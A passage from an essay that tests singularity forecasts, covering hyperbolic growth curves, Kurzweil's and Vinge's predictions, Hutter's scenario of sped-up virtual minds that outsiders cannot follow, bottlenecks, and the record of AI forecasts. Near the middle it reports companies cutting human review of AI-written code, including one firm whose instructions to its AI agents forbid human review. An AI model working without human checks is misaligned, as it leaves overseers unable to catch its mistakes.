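Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion at those dates. He reads the singularity as a sign of a turning point, after which the pace of global change will begin to slow. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* takes a similar view and compares the coming change with what happened to population. The comparison supports the idea that a hyperbolic trend can end in a slowdown, but it gives much less support to the date. The population growth rate peaked 63 years before von Foerster's singularity, and the number of people added each year peaked in 1990, 36 years before it. If technology followed the same course, its turning point would already be well in the past.

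In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis collected thirteen sets of milestones and treated the milestones as equally important, so that a shorter gap between them means a faster rise in complexity. He then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, rising steeply and then leveling off. He chose the logistic curve, citing the quality of the fit and common sense, and concluded that complexity had already reached its maximum rate of growth.

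Two decades later, Modis compared the two curves with events. The exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he found none. The S-curve puts the next one around 2033, and he thinks it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This is a real test, but Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might count the deep-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s or the invention of CRISPR gene editing, and the exponential would then fit much better.

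A standard reply to Modis is that one S-curve often takes over from another, so total progress can keep accelerating. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), he accepts that S-curves form such cascades but says periods of slow growth separate the curves. Computing fits this pattern poorly, because it kept getting cheaper as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, without a lull long enough to break the trend.

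### What should move first in the economy

World output also grew hyperbolically, and even more steeply than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* describes its path from the year 1 to 1973 as "quadratic-hyperbolic", or roughly proportional to 1/(T − t)². In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette dated a singularity in both population and economic indices to 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a transition to a new kind of behaviour, which they thought might already have begun.

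That date has not yet arrived, but past data barely constrain it. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to population data up to 2000. All three fitted decently, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 in place of von Foerster's 0.99, so a small change in the exponent moves the date by ten years. Data from after 2000 narrow the choice, but by then population was deviating from the curve.

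In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked which quantities should change first if computers and AI were about to cause explosive economic growth, rather than extending a curve. His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour. If it replaces them easily, businesses will devote more of their spending to computing as it gets cheaper. Owners of capital will then receive a growing share of income, computers and software will make up more of the capital stock, and productivity growth will accelerate. If it replaces them poorly, computing will make up a shrinking share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and growth will depend on the parts that computers can't improve.

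Nordhaus found that most of his indicators weren't behaving as an approaching singularity would require. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near. Later figures haven't clearly changed that conclusion. American labour productivity grew faster in 2023 and 2024 than in most of the 2010s, but no faster than around 2000, and a few years of faster growth can't establish a lasting acceleration.

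These tests are valuable because they could give a warning before the event, as the population growth rate did. Their weakness is that they measure the economy, and if AI systems began to improve rapidly inside a few companies, national productivity figures might not show it until later. Nordhaus's result is therefore better evidence about an economic singularity than about an intelligence explosion.

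### The record on machines

The best-known forecasts about machines combine claims that are easy to check with claims that are nearly impossible to check.

| Forecast | Evidence so far | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff (1985): enormous growth within years of machines matching the whole computer science community | No AI system does the field's work without people | Condition not yet met |
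| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | No superhuman intelligence in the general sense by 2023 | Disputable, because "means" has no test |
| Vinge (1993): the event itself between 2005 and 2030 | It didn't come before 2005 | Pending |
| Kurzweil: a computer that passes for human by 2029 | AI converses fluently, but the deadline hasn't arrived | Pending |
| Kurzweil: about 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 by 2023 | About 10^14 | Missed a hundredfold |
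| Kurzweil: the Singularity around 2045 | Depends on which part of the claim one checks | Pending |

Solomonoff listed six future milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to a machine many times as capable as the whole computer science community. One of them, a machine that can read almost any material and absorb most of it, is close to what language models now do. But his equations for runaway growth start from machines that match that whole community, so his forecast of an explosion can't be proved wrong until such machines exist. His assumption that computing costs would halve every four years was, if anything, cautious.

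Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. METR put that model's time horizon at three and a half minutes, so it was not the superhuman intelligence Vinge meant. But he had written only that the technological means to create one would exist. If engineers later build such an intelligence and find that the chips and methods of 2023 would have been enough, he was right, although nobody could have known it at the time. If they don't, his defenders can always say that the means existed and nobody had worked out how to use them.

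Vinge did better with his warning sign, a levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s, which did not happen. Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, but total performance kept climbing because designers put more transistors and more processors on each chip. This is weak evidence about superhuman intelligence, since hardware could keep improving for decades without producing it.

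Kurzweil's hardware forecast is the clearest failure of the group. He projected that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, roughly his estimate of the computing power of a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares this projection with his own later data and finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude, or between six and seven doublings. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, he would be about thirteen years early. The shortfall shows that a smooth exponential was a poor guide to the quantity for which he had the most data. It doesn't refute his dates for AI, because companies can buy more chips when each one is more expensive than expected, and AI companies have done so on a huge scale.

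The 2029 forecast has an unusually good test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on detailed rules. Three judges will each interview the computer and three human rivals for two hours apiece, then decide which are human. Even someone who thinks the Turing test is a bad measure of intelligence can say who won. Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about what follows, because a computer might pass without being able to do AI research.

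Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 can be checked only in part. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If that means computing power, people can check it once they agree how much to credit to a brain. His larger claim, that technological change will have transformed human life irreversibly, has no threshold. By contrast, von Foerster's population formula was wrong by tens of billions of people, and demographers could say when it went wrong and learn from the reasons. In 2046 one person may cite implants and artificial scientists as evidence that the transformation has come, while another may disagree because people still raise children and go to work, and neither will have a figure that could settle it.

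## Would those who are speeding up notice a singularity?

Even a forecast with a clear threshold could come true without those most involved knowing it. Hutter describes a case in which computing power grows explosively, as a forecaster predicted, but the minds at the centre of it notice nothing unusual.

His scenario is a society of software minds in a virtual world, something like an online game populated by scans of human brains. He assumes that a computer could simulate everything in nature, including human minds, and that nothing stops the society from gaining more computing power. The software minds are the insiders, and the outsiders are ordinary people whose brains still run at their usual speed.

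### Eight years in less than four

Suppose the insiders do the research that makes computers faster, and speed doubles after every two years of their work. Successive rounds then last 2, 1, ½, ¼ calendar years, and so on. Suppose too that the computers speed up everything in the virtual world by the same factor, including thoughts, conversations and clocks.

| Round | Speed | Calendar time | Subjective time | Calendar total | Subjective total |
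|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 4 | 6 months | 2 years | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 4 | 8 | 3 months | 2 years | 3.75 years | 8 years |

The insiders live through eight years in 3.75 calendar years, and each round feels like the one before. In the fourth round, an hour-long dinner takes seven and a half calendar minutes, but it still feels like an hour because the food, the talk and the clock have all sped up. Only the outside world seems different, moving at an eighth of its normal speed. Hutter remarks that outsiders would look slower but not dumber.

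A simple version of this already exists in programs that learn to play Atari games. *The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018) points out that these programs can go through thousands of frames a second, while people play at 15 to 60. The game speeds up along with the program, so the program has no less time for each move relative to its own speed.

If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into the first four calendar years. Hutter says the insiders' endless future would then fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to them to slow to a halt. But no insider would ever reach the singularity. Someone who lived for 80 subjective years from the start would go through 40 rounds and die about a tenth of a millisecond before the fourth calendar year ended.

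Computer speed doubles every two years on the insiders' calendar, so they see exponential growth with no singularity on any date. Outsiders see the same computers speed up hyperbolically. Hutter compares this to a fall into a black hole, but in reverse. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer never sees them cross the horizon. In Hutter's scenario, outsiders measure a finite time until the singularity, while insiders measure an infinite one.

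### Where the extra computing power goes

Life feels unchanged in this example because all the extra computing power goes into speeding up the whole world. Each insider makes the same decisions after the same amount of subjective thought, and the society makes the same discoveries in the same number of subjective years. In the fourth round, individuals and society both get eight times as much done per calendar year. Whether this makes them more intelligent depends on whether we measure intelligence by subjective time or calendar time.

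The society could instead use the extra computing power to add individuals. Nobody would think faster, and Hutter argues that each individual's intelligence would stay bounded, even with better algorithms, because each would still have limited computing power. A larger society could produce more inventions per calendar year, and its collective intelligence might explode, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter doubts that a colony keeps getting more intelligent indefinitely as it grows, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve when more individuals take part.

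*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, is more pessimistic about adding AI agents. It argues that more agents don't help produce new insights, because those have to come one after another. That seems too strong, since different groups can try rival ideas at the same time. Spigler expects a varied population of agents to find solutions that a single agent would miss.

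Adding individuals is the case closest to current trends in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, projects the past decade's growth in computing power and efficiency forward another ten years. The number of AI systems that can run could then multiply by more than the number of people on Earth. An insider in such a society might not feel any smarter, but would almost certainly notice ten billion new individuals.

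A third possibility is to speed up only the agents and not their surroundings. Each agent then has more time to think about each event but learns less per subjective hour. Hutter expects this to make individuals more reflective and improve their decisions, up to a point. A chess player with eight hours for each move instead of one would probably play better. But a doctor waiting eight times as long for a test result would soon run out of things to think about. A committee could also debate for longer between events, so its decisions might improve too.

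Hutter concludes that individuals wouldn't experience an intelligence explosion even if one happened. This is plausible if the whole world speeds up or the population grows, but much less plausible if only the agents speed up, because they would see their surroundings slow down and would make better decisions.

### What outsiders would see

For outsiders, it matters more whether the computers take up more space. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer, and events inside become too fast for outsiders to follow. At first they could record the events and replay them slowly, but at eight times human speed, a month of recordings would take eight months to watch. Eventually their recorders would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse properties such as heat.

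Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only so much. Implants wouldn't help for long, because the artificial part of the mind would gradually take over the thinking and the person would become an insider.

In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter while their efficiency stays fixed. Outsiders would have to compete with them for resources. Hutter expects the outsiders to lose and flee, and the computers to catch up with them eventually. The outsiders might not understand this explosion, but they would certainly notice it. Computing today is growing in both ways, since companies are building more computers as well as faster ones.

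The economist Robin Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, doubts that outsiders would lose their understanding so abruptly. Foragers who lived near farmers, and farmers who lived near industrial cities, also found the faster society harder to follow, but there was no sharp boundary past which they couldn't understand it. Hanson adds that industry has displaced older uses of land much more slowly than farming did, relative to how fast each economy grew. These are good reasons to expect a gradual loss of contact. However, farmers and city dwellers had the same kind of brain and thought at the same speed, so the comparison may not hold for minds a thousand times faster.

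Hutter has another argument, about information rather than speed. A program compresses text by replacing repeated patterns with shorter codes. Once no patterns are left, the result looks random. A virtual society would have good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory, so Hutter suggests that the society might look to outsiders more and more like noise.

*The Physical Limits of Communication* (Lachmann, Newman and Moore) proves a similar result for radio waves and light. The message that carries the most information for a given amount of energy has the same spectrum as the glow of a warm object, and an observer who doesn't know the code can't tell the two apart. If any pattern gave the message away, the sender could have coded it more efficiently.

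The proof applies only to someone who doesn't know the code. A compressed novel looks random, but anyone with the right program can read it, and insiders could give outsiders that program. Lachmann and colleagues also describe a limit without showing how to reach it, so a real society would probably leave some patterns. Looking like noise also has little to do with intelligence, since a compressed file of shopping lists looks as random as a compressed physics library. The noise argument gives outsiders a reason to distrust their impressions, but they can't use it to judge whether anything inside has become more intelligent.

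Outsiders could know that something was happening without reading the insiders' messages. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers agrees with Hutter that outsiders probably couldn't observe the whole process, but he expects even an inward explosion to have external effects. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle in the near future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy, so outsiders see little until a company decides to release a system. Disclosure could solve that problem without outsiders having to think faster.

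### When thinking has to wait

The speed-up is uniform only if everything the insiders depend on accelerates with them. But in Hutter's own account, the insiders get faster computers by sending designs to factories in the outside world. Spigler lists maintenance, manufacturing and gathering experimental data as work that would always need the outside world and might limit the speed-up.

Suppose each doubling of speed takes eighteen months of subjective thought followed by six calendar months in a factory.

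| Round | Speed of thought | Calendar time | Subjective time | Subjective time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 months | 2 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 | 15 months | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 4 | 10.5 months | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 8 | 8.25 months | 5.5 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 512 | about 6 months | 257.5 years | 256 years |

Insiders would notice a change, but they would probably call it stagnation. Outsiders see the rounds get shorter and settle at about six months, the kind of minimum generation time that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes. For insiders, the rounds get longer, from two years for their early computers to more than two and a half centuries by the tenth round, nearly all of it spent waiting for the factory.

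They could fill the time with work that needs nothing from outside. Spigler thinks mathematics, computer science and philosophy could benefit greatly, and that scientists could alternate between fast thinking inside and slow experiments outside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines AI researchers devoting the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes to one problem. That might well be enough to settle a hard mathematical question, but it wouldn't shorten a ten-year medical trial.

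Experiments that run on computers are harder to classify. They speed up if the hardware gets faster, but not if researchers only get better software for thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu analysed data from four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, research labour can readily replace computing power, but it can hardly do so in a second model that includes the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, fast AI researchers would spend much of their subjective time waiting for results.

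People can hold up the work too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review of that code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the code whether or not it is valuable.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. After the order, changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to final approval than comparable changes by people. The company kept pace mainly by skipping human review. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

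Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one firm, StrongDM, gives its AI agents, which forbid human review of code. Removing people brings a company closer to Hutter's uniform speed-up, but it also removes a check on mistakes. Only the part of life that runs on computers can be sped up this way. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't bring an election forward or turn a stranger into an old friend over a weekend, so these slower processes would still set the pace of most people's lives.

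### How insiders could find out

Insiders who can see outside can notice the speed-up. In the fourth round of the original example, they could time the interval between sunrises over a real city and find that a day there lasted eight of their own. Hutter's argument assumes that they have no such outside clock, but this fits badly with the rest of his scenario, because insiders who order computers from outside factories must know when the computers arrive. An isolated society could miss the speed-up if outsiders supplied all its hardware, but then it wouldn't be driving its own acceleration.

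Insiders could use an outside clock to tell whether they had sped up, but to tell whether they had become more intelligent, they could return to old problems and compare their new answers with their earlier ones. Anthropic does something similar each time it releases a model, asking it to speed up the same code for training a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, but the comparison between models is still informative because they all start with the same code.

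A virtual society could test whether it was becoming more intelligent or only faster by retaking the same exams every decade. If only its speed had changed, the marks would stay the same, because the exam clock would have sped up with the students. If the insiders had become more intelligent, the marks would rise until the exams were too easy to measure any further gain. Chalmers likewise expects changes to the insiders' algorithms to produce qualitative differences that would be noticeable even during a speed explosion.

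Insiders could also compare themselves with one another. Hutter admits that his scenarios are caricatures, and that a real virtual society would contain faster and slower minds and more and less intelligent ones. He notes that faster minds would experience slower social progress than their neighbours. This variety makes an intelligence explosion easier to observe, though Hutter still thinks one might be unobservable. If one of two friends of the same age runs eight times as fast as the other, they will be seven years apart in age after one calendar year. Someone who refuses an upgrade may find that former colleagues now solve in minutes problems that used to take the whole group weeks. These comparisons would work less well if each group talked only to minds like its own.

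### Not felt, not detectable, not real

Hutter compares an intelligence explosion that nobody perceives to a tree falling in a forest with no one around to hear it. The comparison makes it easy to confuse three claims: that insiders don't feel the change, that nobody can detect it, and that it didn't occur.

His argument supports the claim about feeling if minds and surroundings speed up together, because nobody can feel how fast their own brain runs when everything around them keeps pace. The argument doesn't extend to growth in intelligence, because people might well notice that they could follow proofs that were once too hard for them. Whether they would get used to such gains is a separate question that doesn't depend on speed.

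For nobody to be able to detect the change, there would have to be no outside clock, no useful records and no differences between individuals, and outsiders would have to miss the new factories and the electricity they use. Hutter shows that detection might fail for a particular observer, especially an ordinary human watching a very fast society, but this is far from showing that it must fail for everyone.

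Neither of these claims implies that nothing happened. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) defines the speed of an intelligence explosion as how fast the intelligence of AI systems changes, as opposed to the changes people perceive around them. By that definition, an explosion that no one noticed would still be an explosion. Whether the falling tree makes a sound likewise depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or something heard.

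In a uniform speed-up, though, there may be no intelligence explosion for the insiders to miss. Their computers have become much faster, which anyone with access to the hardware could confirm, so a speed explosion has certainly occurred. But the insiders get the same marks on the same exams after the same amount of subjective work, so if intelligence means the quality of thought, it hasn't changed.

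Someone who counts speed as intelligence will disagree, with some reason. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. But to an insider running at that speed, the achievement could feel like five years of hard work with a large team. Chalmers suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms and stipulating which counts as a gain in intelligence. A forecaster who did this in advance would know whether to measure the gain by time on an outside clock or by results on the old exams.

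## Does the limit of prediction recede as intelligence rises?

A society could do better on the same forecasting tests every year and still have little idea what the next few years would bring. In Vinge's 1993 account, human models of the future fail once minds greater than ours drive progress. He expected the arrival of such minds to surprise even the researchers who caused it, who might believe they were only adjusting parameters in an AI model that had never done anything remarkable.

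Vinge called a human-level mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". Such a mind reaches conclusions that ordinary people could reach, given enough time. "Strong superhumanity" would be qualitatively better than a human mind, and he admitted it's hard to say what it would be like. His limit of prediction mainly concerns the strong kind.

### Can anyone forecast that forecasts will fail?

Taken strictly, the claim that people can know nothing about the world after superhuman intelligence undermines itself, because they then couldn't know that world will be strange or fast-changing either. The claim that particular forecasts will fail doesn't have this problem. A casino owner can predict that nobody will foresee the next number on a fair roulette wheel and still predict the year's takings quite closely.

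Chess is a closer comparison. Suppose a club player watches a grandmaster play a program rated 800 Elo points higher. The odds favor the program 100 to 1, so, leaving draws aside, the club player can be 99% confident that it will win. But she can't predict its moves, because if she could, she could play them herself and be as strong as the program. A lead of 1,200 points would make the winner even easier to predict, but not the moves.

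Her forecast depends on knowing the program's goal. If its programmers might have built it to lose as quickly as possible, she couldn't predict the result from its strength alone. She also couldn't use strength to predict the result of a game between two equally strong programs. A world with many superhuman minds, whose goals people don't know, would be more like these harder cases.

Vinge's claim is coherent if it specifies which forecasts will fail. Suppose that each year forecasters answer a thousand yes-or-no questions about the next year's science and technology, and that they normally get 70% right, while guessing would get 50%. If their score fell to nearly 50% after superhuman minds took over research, that would support Vinge's claim. If it stayed at 70%, he would be wrong about forecasts of this kind.

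### The exchange of 1998

Vinge's critics pressed him on this in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list.

Nick Bostrom separated the claim that the future would be unpredictable from the claims that superintelligence would arrive and that progress would become almost vertical. He thought the first could be false even if the other two were true. Anyone who fully accepted that the future would be unpredictable would have no reason to try to steer events toward a good outcome, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of anything they did.

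Bostrom suggested that forecasters could start from a superintelligence's values. If its creators succeed in giving it the values they want, a forecaster can ask what those values are likely to be and what kind of world would best satisfy them. This is like predicting a chess result from the program's strength and its goal. He recognised that the creators might make a mistake, and that it might be hard to work out which world best satisfies a given value.

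Robin Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between humans facing superhumans and goldfish facing humans. Goldfish can't understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything. People can, and they can also learn new concepts and work in groups that understand more than any member does. Hanson expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point where prediction suddenly fails. In the discussion that Hanson organised, Hal Finney added that even ants can predict some of what humans do. That seems true, but such predictions are of limited use to ants, which can't predict that someone will build a road over their nest.

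In his replies, Vinge conceded that nothing had to become infinite. He had liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one is needed. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he thought it was easier to defend the milder claim that progress would be less knowable than in the past. In *Singularity*, a later message to the list, Vinge (1998) described such progress as "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

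Vinge even offered a forecast about the world beyond the singularity, once suggesting that people might be able to attain any goal they could state if they could measure success objectively. He accepted that another participant, Michael Nielsen, had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. Like a forecast that the stronger chess player will win, Vinge's suggestion predicts results but not how anyone will achieve them.

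In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in the milder wording and mainly disputed the timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that the world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technology, but Vinge thought comparable change was likely within a few years of superhuman AI. Hanson took him to mean that faster minds or machines produce faster progress. He doubted this because progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without faster brains, and computers had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

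### A horizon that moves with the forecaster

Alexander Chislenko, another participant, preferred to talk about a horizon because a horizon depends on the observer. How far ahead people can see varies with their knowledge and abilities, and he thought most people had already lost sight of where civilisation was going.

If the limit of prediction depends on the forecaster's intelligence, it should move further into the future as that intelligence grows. Something that looks incomprehensible from 1993 might be fairly clear to an enhanced person in 2040, who would have a new limit further ahead. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil expects people to expand their thinking with machines until they can consider things they could not have considered even a year earlier. But considering a possibility is easier than predicting whether it will happen.

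The post *The event horizon is near* proposes that Kurzweil's singularity is really an event horizon. The horizon looks like a singularity from a fixed position outside a black hole, but to someone falling in, it always appears further down. Kurzweil had used the same metaphor in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), where he said that it would be hard to see past the horizon but that people could still make meaningful inferences about what lay beyond it.

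Bostrom used the black hole differently in 2026. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said it might be impossible to know exactly when humanity crosses into the singularity. Someone who falls into a black hole passes the event horizon and can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

In the post, the horizon always seems to lie ahead, whereas Bostrom's traveller has crossed it without noticing. Bostrom's version fits the physics of the crossing, but a falling astronaut could still know when it happened. If she knew that the black hole had four million times the Sun's mass, she could calculate that its horizon lay about 12 million kilometres from the centre. The post's joke that gravity would tear her apart near the horizon is true of a black hole only a few times as heavy as the Sun. At the horizon of the larger one, she would hardly feel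 the difference in pull between her head and her feet.

Bostrom's comparison is mainly about irreversibility. A society might pass the last point at which it could stop a change, and life might look ordinary the next day. Passing that point doesn't mean the society's foresight has improved or worsened.

The claim that nobody ever reaches the limit is also less significant than it seems. A prediction horizon is a distance ahead of the forecaster, so nobody can reach it however poor their foresight becomes. A driver in fog never reaches the edge of what she can see, but she should care if visibility falls from a kilometre to ten metres.

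### Foresight has to keep up with change

The distance to the horizon depends on how much change a forecaster can foresee and how fast change happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster can foresee 40 units of change and the world changes by 4 units a year. The horizon is then 10 years away. The last column is for a person whose foresight never improves.

| What happens | Foresight | Change per year | Horizon | Horizon if foresight stays at 40 |
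|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 4 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Both double | 80 | 8 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Foresight doubles, pace quadruples | 80 | 16 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Foresight quadruples, pace doubles | 160 | 8 | 20 years | 5 years |

More intelligence moves the horizon further away only in the last row, where foresight grows faster than the pace of change. If both double, the horizon stays ten years ahead, which might feel normal. If the pace of change grows faster than foresight, people see fewer years ahead than before, even if they have become much better forecasters.

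The table assumes a steady pace up to the horizon. If the pace instead starts at 4 units a year and doubles every five years, 40 units go by in about 6.3 years rather than 10. In a uniform speed-up, the horizon need not shorten as measured by insiders' own clocks. If the pace doubles, a forecaster who can still forecast 40 units ahead has a horizon of only 5 calendar years, but insiders experience those years as 10.

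In chaotic systems, foresight probably grows much more slowly than intelligence. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely extends useful forecasts by two days. Measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends them by only about twenty.

Forecasters also have to predict other minds, which may be improving as well. A chess player who gains 1,000 Elo points will find her old opponents much easier to beat and can predict the results with confidence. If they all gain 1,000 points too, she is no better at predicting who will win than before.

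More intelligent societies could make parts of the future easier to predict by planning together. A passenger can predict when a train will leave next month because the railway company has published a timetable and tries to keep to it. Such predictions depend on people agreeing to plans and keeping to them, and faster competition might make that harder.

AI systems give some early evidence about whether foresight rises with other abilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes four quarterly tournaments in which the forecasting platform Metaculus gave AI bots and its top human forecasters the same questions about future events. The humans won every quarter by a large margin. They still led individual bots in May 2026, though the bots kept improving. By then AI systems were writing much of the code at some AI companies, so their forecasting had not kept pace with their coding. The remaining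 gap between the bots and the human forecasters might close.

### Vertical ahead and flat behind

Another argument that the singularity is unremarkable is based on the shape of exponential growth. The bend in an exponential curve moves whenever someone extends and rescales the chart. For this reason, the technology writer Kevin Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage" that moves along with the people approaching it. His essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, prompted a reply from Kurzweil in 2006.

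For an exponential, this is correct. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, so that A(t) = 2^(t/2). Its growth over the next ten years is

A(t + 10)/A(t) = 2^5 = 32

whatever the date t. An observer who sets today's value at 1 always sees 32 ten years ahead and 1/32 ten years behind.

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made the same point in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it follows one smooth curve. He asked readers to compare how a forecast of near-human AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years had actually felt. He expected living through the singularity to be "impressive but manageable".

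Hyperbolic growth looks different at different dates. The next table shows how much the exponential and hyperbolic quantities from the first comparison of growth curves each grow in the six months after a given date.

| Time since the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 times | 1.14 times |
| 2 years | 1.19 times | 1.33 times |
| 3 years | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 3.25 years | 1.19 times | 3 times |
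| 3.5 years | 1.19 times | Infinite |

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. An observer with a calendar can notice this, and rescaling today's value doesn't make the curve look as it did before. The smooth-curve argument therefore fails for growth with a finite-time singularity. It would work only if the observer's clock sped up in step with the doublings, so that each one took the same subjective time. That is the uniform speed-up again, which doesn't apply to people with ordinary bodies and calendars.

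Kelly himself mixed up the two kinds of growth. He used a chart of historical milestones, which follows a hyperbolic curve. Like the lists described earlier, such a chart puts the singularity at whatever date its maker counts back from. Kurzweil was right to reply that nobody can forecast by extending it.

Kurzweil's numbers can cause the same confusion. Bess, in *Appendix L*, reads him as claiming that progress doubled in twenty years and would double again in fourteen, then in seven. If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into a few decades. But ordinary exponential growth produces similar intervals if each contains an equal *amount* of progress. If the rate of progress doubles every decade from 2000, the first twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate takes about 12.5 years, the second 6.6 and the third 4.5. These intervals also keep shrinking, but their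 sum grows without limit.

Altman's essay also contains forecasts that don't fit a plain exponential. He wrote that progress would keep accelerating and that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. If a measure of AI had been doubling every two years, the first speedup would shorten the doubling time to about ten weeks, and the second to about six days. The curve could still be smooth, but anyone timing the doublings would see that progress had sped up.

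Steady exponential growth can also change people's lives suddenly, because some things it is measured against, such as a person's working speed, stay fixed. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil gave the example of the internet. When its predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million looks identical on a logarithmic chart, but it changed the lives of far more people. Similarly, a doubling that takes machines from a tenth of a person's working speed to a fifth may matter less to that person's job than one that takes them from three-quarters of that speed to one and a half times it.

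### Getting used to it

Altman argues from habituation as well as from the curve. He says people quickly go from amazement that AI can write a good paragraph to asking when it will write a good novel. Wonders "become routine", and expectations rise with capabilities. Vinge noticed something similar. When he began writing, new ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He thought the idea of a singularity would become commonplace too, but that the event itself might still be a great surprise.

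Kelly went further and claimed that people can't perceive a change of this kind while they are living through it. He compared it to the origin of language. The comparison is less convincing because language didn't appear within one lifetime and its first speakers kept no records. People who used chatbots in 2022 and coding agents in 2026 can remember both, and they can look up what they expected in between.

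Not everyone close to the work gets used to the change. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) describes feeling "a sense of vertigo" when he looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, because he knows something about what lies behind the rising lines. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and he may feel the change more strongly than most people because he watches it more closely.

Written forecasts are better evidence than feelings, because habituation can't alter them afterwards. If people's expectations kept up with AI, their forecasts should be about right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of its problems,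 matching the 2030 forecast years early, though the institute cautions that the problems change, so later scores could be lower. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks.

Other forecasts did better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts people registered for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated the growth of AI revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. One participant, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Recent AI progress hasn't surprised everyone, and the forecasts that missed were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

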